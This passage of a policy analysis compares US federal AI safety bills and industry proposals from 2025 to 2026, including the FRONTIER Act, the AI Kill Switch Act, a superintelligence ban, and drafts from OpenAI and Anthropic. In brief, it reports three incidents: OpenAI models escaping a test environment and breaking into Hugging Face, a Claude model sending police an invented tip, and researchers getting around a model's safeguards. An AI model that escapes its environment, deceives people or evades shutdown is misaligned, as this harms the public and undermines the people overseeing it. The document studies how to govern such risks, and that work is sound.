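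At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order, but the Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary had chosen, would also decide the case. Courts could not review a provisional order until there was a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A Secretary who let the order lapse on April 19 would therefore have halted a model for 45 days without defending the decision in an ordinary lawsuit. The act limits this tactic by forbidding a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

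Once an order was final, the developer could challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, which would apply the usual test of whether the decision was arbitrary or unlawful. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring ten years in prison.

Each order would apply to a particular developer and its models, including modified copies and later models trained largely on their outputs. It could stop development and internal use as well as public access. This matters because a company might never release an AI system that speeds up AI research. CAIP's 2025 draft had dropped its training permit and relied on emergency powers to deal with such systems. The 2024 draft had gone much further than Section 8 by allowing a moratorium on all frontier AI.

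Section 8 would also take power away from officials, because it would be the only way for any part of the government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could ask a court to block controls like these. The government could answer that it was concerned about national security in general and not an imminent catastrophe, and it might win.

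### Where the idea of licensed verifiers came from

King traces IVOs to the "regulatory markets" that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed in April 2023. In their scheme, the government decides what outcomes it wants, licensed private regulators compete to achieve them, and developers buy the services of one of these regulators. Hadfield and Clark had published an earlier version in 2019, so the idea predates CAIP, which was founded in June 2023.

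Fathom says it "developed and championed" the independent verification model and works on it with policymakers across the country. In 2025 it supported California's SB 813, under which the state would have approved private bodies to certify AI developers that volunteered. Certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits, as in Ball's plan for private governance. The FRONTIER Act makes verification compulsory for the largest companies and gives the legal protection to the verifier rather than the developer.

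Fathom's part in the FRONTIER Act is hard to establish. It thanked the sponsors for accepting improvements "from across the field" but did not claim any as its own. Representative Scott Peters credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates without naming them (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Fathom very probably influenced the bill, since it had spent years promoting the bill's central mechanism, but the evidence is circumstantial. The evidence that CAIP influenced the bill is weaker. CAIP's 2025 draft also relied on private auditors, but their approval was a step toward a permit, which the FRONTIER Act does not have.

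The act repeatedly refers to its definitions by letter, although they are numbered, so a reader has to work out that "subsection (l)" means the twelfth definition. CAIP's 2024 draft had similar errors, but this bill came from two congressional offices, so such errors are not limited to bills written by advocacy groups.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the AI Kill Switch Act

In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent was running on OpenAI models, one of them unreleased. OpenAI said the models had escaped a test environment where it was measuring how well they could carry out complex cyberattacks. The company called the incident unprecedented and said it was adding stronger protections around future training and evaluations.

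Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a company to use that ability in certain emergencies, including a loss of control.

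A bipartisan bill would allow penalties of up to $2 million a day for companies without a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for those that disobey a shutdown order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, would decide which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. This avoids writing a compute threshold into the law, but developers would not know whether the law applied to them until the agency finished its rules.

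The break-in gave Lieu an example of the specific harm he had once said a law would need to prevent, but his bill appeared within days of the news and was probably already in preparation. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, also cited that week's escape as a reason for her bill. CAIP had expected a crisis to make legislation possible, and this incident at least helped two bills get attention.

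It is less clear that a shutdown order would have stopped the break-in. The agent was running inside OpenAI's own evaluation, and the attack was over before the public knew about it. The duty to maintain a kill switch might have helped, but only if someone at OpenAI had noticed the attack in time to use it. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot switch off copies on other people's computers, so the agency would have to exempt such models or in effect prohibit them. The open-weight provisions in CAIP's 2024 draft tried to avoid that choice.

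The safety groups Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI praised the bill. Frazier (2026) was more critical of the lawmakers who wanted kill switches, arguing in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remained dangerously unclear who would give the order, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

The two July bills differ on some of these questions and would conflict if both passed, so Congress would have to decide whether Commerce or Homeland Security was in charge. The FRONTIER Act gives the decision to Commerce and makes Section 8 the only way to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to that section. Without such a reference in the Kill Switch Act, a developer could argue that a Homeland Security order on the same grounds was unenforceable.

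Neither bill moved quickly. The FRONTIER Act, now H.R. 9925, went to two House committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in Energy and Commerce. On September 16, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act on AI immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The next day, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor.

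Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that Lieu was the new House Democratic caucus chair and wanted Congress to pass shutdown powers in the lame duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

### Liability

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor S. 2938 would let victims sue AI developers. The nearest federal equivalent to CAIP's liability rules is the AI LEAD Act, which Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill treats AI systems as products and would let an injured person sue a developer in federal court over a careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about what the system would do. A claim could also succeed under a form of strict liability if the system was defective and unreasonably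 dangerous. State attorneys general and the federal government could also sue.

A business that uses someone else's AI system could be liable if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. The act also restricts contract terms that waive people's rights or unreasonably limit a developer's liability.

The AI LEAD Act goes further in one respect than CAIP's 2025 draft, which allowed private suits only by groups with at least $1 billion in damages. Under the Act, a hospital chain that lost $200 million to a faulty AI agent could sue by itself, and so could the parents of a teenager harmed by a chatbot. Cases involving children and chatbots were prominent when Durbin and Hawley introduced the bill. The bill has no compute threshold and does not single out catastrophes, so it would affect many companies that CAIP meant to leave alone.

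A draft House bill on AI liability also appeared in October 2026, but it cannot receive a vote until a member introduces it.

### The 10^26 problem

S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act both use a threshold of 10^26 operations, as do the laws in California and New York. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, 2026, by Anthropic's chief science officer, put that threshold in doubt. It reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations, in many cases considerably less.

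The FRONTIER Act counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, so a developer cannot lower it by moving work out of the initial training run. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification that Anthropic's figure already includes those later stages, so this rule does not change it.

Anthropic would probably still be covered, because a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. A participant in the same discussion noted that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations. But most of the act's duties concern frontier models, and the smaller Claude models would not qualify as such. Anthropic could release one without a transparency report, and the Secretary could not normally suspend it under Section 8, however dangerous it proved. A competitor that kept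 every model below the threshold would have no duties under the act. S. 2938 has the same gap, since its testing program covers only systems above 10^26 operations.

The Under Secretary could not fix this, because the FRONTIER Act allows the threshold to be raised but not lowered. Chilson had called CAIP's 2024 draft a one-way ratchet toward stricter rules, but this threshold can only be loosened. King thought officials should be able to raise or lower it, or to cover any model that scored high enough on demanding benchmarks. S. 2938 allows changes in either direction, but only if Congress passes a resolution approving them.

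Kaplan's figures also make CAIP's much-criticized threshold of 10^24 operations look better than it did in 2024. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have crossed it, though it falls below the current threshold of 10^26. The 2024 draft also covered any system close to the frontier, whatever its compute. The 2025 draft's spending threshold of $1 billion would have done worse. An Nvidia H100 chip that performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need some 69 million hours to reach 10^26, which costs about $140 million at $2 an hour. Unless the draft counted everything a developer spent on training, it could have missed the same models that the 10^26 threshold misses.

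Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its developer trains it further, is one possible alternative to compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies use it to set limits on themselves. Kaplan saw advantages in this but warned that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A statute based on loss could therefore misclassify a model whose most dangerous skills came from that stage.

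The most practical remedy is probably to keep a compute threshold as a first filter and let officials designate other models by what they can do, as Sexton recommended and European law already provides. The figures are a harder problem for chip reporting. CAIP wanted to know who was accumulating chips because it assumed that a dangerous project would need a great many. If frontier models need less computing power than outsiders believed, smaller clusters matter too, and a reporting rule has to cover many more buyers.

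### CAIP's provisions and the nearest introduced bills

Every main provision in CAIP's drafts now has some counterpart in an introduced federal bill. None of these links counts as documented influence, which would require acknowledgement, accepted edits or copied text. Green-Lowe said three offices had accepted CAIP's edits but did not name the offices, so outsiders cannot connect those edits to any row of the table.

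| CAIP provision | Nearest introduced bill | Main differences | Link to CAIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers: four levels of concern (2024) | FRONTIER Act | Three tiers of developers, based on compute, revenue and spending, not on a model's abilities | Resemblance |
| Permits: four kinds (2024), then deployment only (2025) | December 2024 Senate bill; S. 2938 is the closest since | The 2024 bill let an official prohibit a release; S. 2938 requires only participation in testing | Resemblance; Hawley and Blumenthal proposed licensing before CAIP published its draft |
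| Agency: an independent one (2024), then a small federal office (2025) | FRONTIER Act | An Under Secretary in the Commerce Department, without power to license models | Resemblance |
| Audits: required for a permit (2025) | FRONTIER Act | Licensed IVOs report on the largest developers, but an unfavorable report does not block a release | Resemblance; Hadfield, Clark and Fathom are likelier sources |
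| Chip reporting: sales and large data centers | December 2024 Senate bill | Location reports from the largest data centers and identity checks on foreign customers; S. 2938 only asks for proposals on monitoring | Resemblance |
| Whistleblower protection (2024) | Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A separate bill with no permit system; the FRONTIER Act omits the subject | Resemblance; CAIP endorsed the bill, but nothing shows that it supplied text |
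| Liability: strict, joint and several (2024), then lawsuits over losses of at least $1 billion (2025) | AI LEAD Act | Product liability for AI systems of all kinds, with no minimum loss | Resemblance |
| Emergency powers: up to an industry-wide moratorium (2024) | FRONTIER Act, Section 8; AI Kill Switch Act | Orders against particular developers; Section 8 orders lapse after 45 or 90 days unless the Secretary makes new findings | Resemblance |

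## A proposed ban, stalled Senate talks and company drafts, 2025 to December 2026

Congressional staff lost interest when CAIP raised the idea of banning superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, so CAIP never asked Congress for a ban. In September 2026, a senator and a representative proposed one. That month, three other senators were trying to negotiate a milder bill that could pass, and safety groups and AI companies were promoting their own proposals. Anthropic's proposal, which leaked to the press in October, was written as a statute, while the others were frameworks.

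### ControlAI's licensing plan

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* (2025) is a short framework, not a model bill, from ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. It combines a ban on certain AI abilities with a licensing system. The plan would turn the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department office that later became CAISI, into an independent regulator. Commissioners from both parties would run the regulator, as they do the Securities and Exchange Commission, and fees from AI companies could fund it.

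The regulator would issue three kinds of license:

- a training license for models that use more than 10^25 FLOP, which would require a plan for managing risks and shutting the model down;
- a compute license for data centers and cloud providers that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second, which would have to track their hardware and check their customers;
- an application license for developers who build products on a licensed model, who would have to declare each product's purpose and sector.

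The compute license would affect far more organizations than the training license. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its theoretical peak, so about 100 of them would reach the threshold. Running at full speed, those chips would need more than three years to perform 10^25 operations. The low threshold would make it harder to avoid the rules by spreading a training run over many small sites, but it would also cover university clusters and small cloud companies that could not train a frontier model.

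CAIP's drafts had no equivalent of ControlAI's application license. A startup that used a licensed model to schedule hospital appointments would need an application license, although approval would be automatic if its product closely resembled one already licensed. ControlAI wanted to stop companies from building a dangerous general-purpose model and then seeking approval for only one narrow use. But the rule would also require a federal filing for every new kind of product, however harmless.

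The prohibitions would apply even to models below the thresholds. Developers could not build AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, escapes its designated environment, or improves other AI systems. Another prohibition, on systems without a convincing safety case, is worded backwards. It bars developers from building a system "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", which literally permits only systems that lack one.

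ControlAI's proposed ban on AI that improves AI would conflict with how companies already work. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports early signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Read literally, the ban would stop a developer from using a coding assistant to repair its training software. A statute would have to distinguish such help from a system that designs its successor with little human supervision, and many cases fall between the two.

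### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled their bill on September 23, 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). They had announced the plan earlier that month. The bill did not yet have a number.

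*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from Sanders and Casar, proposes to ban the development or deployment of superintelligence. The act would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department was running and had made rules for reviewing models. After that, companies would have to submit plans before development and get the department's final approval before public release. This review process is closer to CAIP's permits than anything in S. 2938 or the December 2024 Senate bill.

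The summary gives no end date for the pause. If a president who disliked the law never appointed anyone to run the department, the pause could last indefinitely. CAIP's 2024 draft gave officials 60 days to decide each application. Supporters of a ban might welcome a long pause, but members who wanted only careful regulation would be voting for something much stricter than they intended.

The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and use. It would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as ignoring shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. A person who broke or evaded the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years; the maximum in CAIP's draft is 25. Sanders and Casar compare the 20-year term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means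 the government dissolves the company.

Neither the summary nor Roll Call's report names an outside group that helped write the bill. The ban and the approval process resemble ControlAI's plan, but the summary has no compute thresholds or bipartisan commission. Nothing public shows that ControlAI supplied any text, and by the test applied to CAIP's drafts, the bill only resembles ControlAI's plan.

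Some safety advocates thought the bill went too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement, but answered that no other industry decides for itself how much risk the public should bear. The bill would make an international agreement official US policy, but nothing in the summary delays the pause until other countries join. President Trump had told the United Nations General Assembly the day before that whoever wins superintelligence wins, so he was very unlikely to sign the bill.

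### Whether existing models meet the definition

"Superintelligence" usually refers to AI that would surpass artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that reasons as well as a human. The bill sets a lower threshold, covering any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

The summary does not specify which humans to compare a model with. Compared with an average adult, the leading models of 2026 already qualify, since they write, translate, program and answer university exam questions at least as well as most people. Whether they qualify when compared with experts depends on how many fields make a "broad range". Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities in 2026. This is specialist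 work, but software security is only one field.

Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs from AI, so the sponsors probably did not mean to order the destruction of every leading chatbot. A court might also read the definition narrowly, because judges tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor. But a company's lawyers would have to advise it before any court had ruled, with prison terms and the company's survival at stake. Comparing models with experts and letting the department specify the tests would remove much of the uncertainty.

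The bill's other test covers AI that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. No public evidence shows that an existing model could do this. Nobody can safely test for it directly, so officials would have to infer the danger from narrower abilities, such as evading a shutdown.

Casar also drew attention to a ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include an AI's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify its own functions. Existing models have at least one of these characteristics. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder during a test (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). If any capacity to deceive is enough,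 this ban would prohibit current models even if the bill's definition of superintelligence did not.

### The Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune talks

The bill with the best chance of passing came from Democrat Amy Klobuchar and two Republicans, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that sources considered it the only viable AI safety bill before 2027 and thought the senators might introduce it the following week. A resigning Anthropic researcher had just warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. CAIP had written its model bills for this kind of moment, but by then it had no money to promote them.

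AI companies and advocacy groups were already giving comments on the unpublished text to Senate staff. Some of those comments may have changed it, but outsiders have no earlier and later versions to compare, so they cannot know whose advice the senators took.

The senators were considering a "duty of care", according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), which relied on a Senate aide and a lobbyist. The Secretary of Commerce could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. CAIP's 2024 draft also contained a duty of care, but injured people could have enforced it in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the negotiators wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models and that their draft would override state AI laws.

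A duty of care lets the rules change with the technology. If a new model turned out to be good at planning cyberattacks, the Secretary could ask for evidence of stronger safeguards without waiting for Congress to define them. But each company would first choose its own precautions, and officials would then have to judge from its evidence whether they were reasonable. How well this worked would depend on the power to block a model and on the expertise of the officials using it. The press reports did not explain how either would work.

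The talks soon ran into disputes over how far the bill should go, which Gold (2026) described in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. By September 16, the chance to act before the midterm elections had almost gone, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). On September 29, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that negotiations had stalled and that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement yet, so any markup would have to wait for the lame duck session.

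Cruz did not say what the senators disagreed about. Politico reported in October that the bill faced resistance from some safety groups and from Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, who wanted the government to have a larger role in reviewing models (Bot Mutiny). According to Newsquawk (2026), sources told Punchbowl, a Washington news outlet, that the senators had been close to proposing a bill but put it on hold because of disagreements with Anthropic. Both explanations could be true, since safety groups wanted more government control and Anthropic was promoting a draft that strictly limited that control.

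The senators also had little reason to hurry, because any compromise would have lost them allies without becoming law that autumn. House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before a recess that lasted until after the election (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus to his opposition to regulation.

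### What safety groups asked for

On September 16, twenty organizations wrote to Senate leaders with three minimum demands. The letter, published by ARI (2026), as Americans for Responsible Innovation is known, asks that:

- the government, and not AI companies, set binding safety standards;
- independent audits be mandatory;
- federal law be a floor that states may build on.

The first demand conflicts with a duty of care that lets each company choose its own precautions, and the third conflicts with the preemption in the Senate draft. The signers also thought whistleblower protections and rules on children's chatbots deserved attention, but did not make them conditions. They did not ask for permits, strict liability or a ban on superintelligence.

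The signers included the Future of Life Institute and three groups that had sponsored California bills: Encode AI, the Secure AI Project and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies also signed. This coalition could better explain which part of the public it represented than CAIP, which had no good answer when congressional staff used to ask. But signing a letter takes little effort, and Thune did not need the signers' votes.

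Americans for Responsible Innovation had outlined in August how such demands might work. Its blueprint would apply only to developers that had trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would have to review the compute threshold regularly and eventually define frontier models by their abilities. These duties would matter a great deal if many leading models now fall below 10^26 FLOP.

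Each developer would have to publish a safety framework covering five kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- AI that automates AI research;
- large-scale manipulation;
- loss of control.

Government examiners would check whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. They would have a standing relationship with each company, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks.

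Private verifiers could help only after a federal official certified that enough qualified firms existed. They would then judge only whether a developer followed its framework, and the government would always judge whether the framework was adequate. The FRONTIER Act gives that second, harder judgment to private organizations from the start. ARI acknowledged that the government probably could not keep examining every developer alone as the industry grew, but thought it should never depend on a private market that might not develop.

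The blueprint also addresses the conflict of interest in CAIP's 2025 draft. Developers would pay examination fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the verifiers. No verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and examiners would rotate. In the later phases, the developer would choose one verifier for each kind of risk, and eventually the government would assign a second. A lenient verifier would then risk having its report compared with a stricter verifier's.

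Under the blueprint, a senior official could halt a model immediately in an emergency, even if it was in use only inside the company. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. It would then stay in force while the court considered the case, up to a fixed limit, and the government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the blueprint does not rule out a second order on the same facts once the first has lapsed.

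Developers would also report every quarter on how much of their AI research was automated and how much of that work people reviewed, and would report major changes within four business days. ARI borrowed this schedule from public companies' reports to investors. The reports would give officials evidence about AI improving AI, but ARI's proposal would not ban the practice, whereas ControlAI's would. No developer would face a penalty for a truthful report alone.

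Preemption would be narrow. A developer that met a federal requirement would also satisfy a state rule on the same conduct, but only if the federal rule was at least as protective. Illinois, for example, could keep an audit rule stricter than the federal one. The whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

Chilson's earlier complaint about a one-way ratchet applies even more to this blueprint than to CAIP's draft, since ARI openly says that safety standards should never fall. ARI says technical requirements may loosen if better methods keep the public just as safe. That is reasonable in principle, but officials would have to measure the safety margin precisely enough to know that it had not shrunk. Congress could also let a bad system expire under the sunset clause, which is a cruder remedy. The blueprint lists only ARI staff as authors and contributors, so it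 does not document a link to CAIP.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published its proposal on June 2. It recommended what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the common elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then preempt state rules on the same risks. Developers would assess severe risks, publish safety frameworks, protect model weights and hire an independent auditor every year. The proposal also supported whistleblower protection and opposed any blanket immunity from liability.

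CAISI would test the most capable models before public release and could recommend changes, but the developer would make the final decision. The developer would also publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI argued that CAISI first needed staff, funding and credibility, and that a single gatekeeper would be less useful than several independent evaluators.

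A deadline protects companies from a slow or hostile agency, but it also means an underfunded agency would have little effect. If five companies submitted models in the same month and CAISI could test only three in time, the other two could go on sale without a completed test. The Institute for Security and Technology made a similar criticism, and added that with roughly five frontier companies, government assessments might be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry.

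Its greater concern was that Congress could override state laws at once, while evaluation methods and certified assessors might take years to develop, so neither level of government would have working rules in the meantime. A statute could prevent this gap by delaying preemption until the federal program was ready, but OpenAI did not propose that. The blueprint also does not define "severe risk", although several duties depend on the term.

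### The bill Anthropic pitched

Anthropic began with a much tougher proposal, a June framework that would have let governments block deployments posing a significant risk of catastrophic harm, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the framework covered models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. The Institute for Security and Technology compared the framework to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft.

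On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. An Anthropic spokesperson said it represented the June proposals, but the draft gave the government a much narrower power to block models. The government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

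The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to issue the order, and no other agency or official could suspend the model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) also reported the 50-person and $1 billion figures.

Independent evaluators would register with Commerce and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours after completing its assessment to tell Commerce. The draft would also require safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It would preempt state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child safety or civil rights laws, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety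 bill after a safety backlash*.

| Proposal | Form | Who examines models | Who could stop one | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Framework | Federal regulator | Regulator, by refusing a license, or its expert board, by ordering a shutdown | Not addressed |
| Sanders–Casar | Bill | New department | Department, by refusing approval | Not addressed in the summary |
| ARI | Framework | Government examiners, with private verifiers later | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court | States may go further |
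| OpenAI | Framework | CAISI and independent assessors | Only the developer | Preempted on frontier safety |
| Anthropic | Draft statute | Private evaluators paid by developers | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Preempted on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

Safety advocates reacted angrily. Gold (2026) observed in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that a company long seen as promoting safety was now on the defensive. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

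One of his main objections was that evaluators could certify themselves, because the draft set no standards for them and required no license. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The ban on results-based payment would not prevent this, because a developer could pay a strict evaluator in full and hire someone else the next year. ARI's fee fund and the FRONTIER Act's licenses would each deal with part of this problem.

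Hashim also thought the draft made a dangerous model too hard to stop. The judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin noticed that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also keep state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, so he thought it would probably make such orders harder to get than they already were.

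The timing could matter more than the legal standard. Suppose an evaluator warns Commerce of an imminent danger on March 4 after assessing a model. ARI's blueprint would let an official halt the model that day and would give them until March 7 to go to court. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary issue a provisional order that day and keep it in force until April 18. Anthropic's draft would require Commerce to prepare its own case, and the model could stay in use until a judge acted.

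Anthropic had reason to fear a power that let the government halt models more quickly. In June, the government had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, after what Politico described as a whirlwind series of phone calls. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, argued that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, but that the standard must not be so high that nobody could use it. He compared the process to court orders against urgent dangers in workplaces. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his defense at length.

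Mowshowitz replied that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas losing control of an AI system could be irreversible. He also pointed out that in workplace cases a judge can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He took the danger of government abuse seriously but wanted officials to be able to stop a model first and defend the decision in court soon afterward. A short order like the one ARI proposed would come closest to meeting both concerns. A developer would lose several days of business if the alarm were false, but waiting for a judge could allow harm that no later ruling would undo.

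Cimino also said the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. This claim is hard to reconcile with the clause barring every other agency from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. The government might argue that an export control restricts foreign access without formally suspending anything. But the June controls had ended access for everyone, so a court would have to decide whether a control with that effect counted as a suspension.

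Critics had a weaker case against the number of deaths in the trigger. Anthropic had taken the figures from California law, and CSIS found thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage throughout current American bills. The FRONTIER Act also limits its emergency orders to imminent catastrophic risks and defines catastrophe with nearly the same figures. Mowshowitz answered that the Hugging Face break-in had strengthened the case for lower thresholds everywhere. None of the AI incidents reported that summer appears to have caused widespread deaths or $1 billion in damage. Under the draft, officials could act before such losses occurred, but they would have to convince a judge that losses on that scale were imminent.

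The draft's rigidity was a more serious problem. Commerce could not set standards for evaluators or define what made a model safe, and the states would lose much of their power to fill the gap. Any improvement would need another act of Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, said a law that preempts state rules should at least create federal ones that can change over time. Hashim did find some of the draft's provisions better than the FRONTIER Act's, including those on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

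Cimino conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in ensuring that developers could shut down a model. He also said the draft preserved lawsuits under state common law and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz accepted that a draft for negotiation need not contain a company's ideal rules, but thought that opening with such weak terms was itself a concession.

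The episode gives some support to Green-Lowe's argument for full bill text. According to Cimino, Anthropic turned its framework into a draft because federal policymakers wanted to see how the ideas would look as a bill. But the text also gave critics precise clauses to attack, as CAIP's draft had done. In June, Anthropic could call for a power to block dangerous models without specifying who would use it or what they would have to prove, but the draft had to specify both.

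### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Cruz will then lose his committee chairmanship, and Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, is in line to succeed him. She wanted more government review of models than his draft provided. By early December, Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune had apparently not announced an agreement, with a few weeks left before the new Congress.

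Anthropic's position had changed too. In late November, its chief executive proposed new principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). One is a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that build their successors. Parekh reports that Anthropic already applied a 14-day version to itself, and describes the wider package as a federal floor and not a ceiling. If Anthropic now accepts that, it has moved toward the coalition's position on state laws and away from its own October draft.

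The principles have won little support so far, and Terry (2026) reported on December 1, in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, that they had been received coolly outside Anthropic. A Democratic Congress may be more willing to give officials power over AI models and less willing to override the states. But a Senate bill will normally need 60 votes to advance, and Trump can veto any bill that passes.
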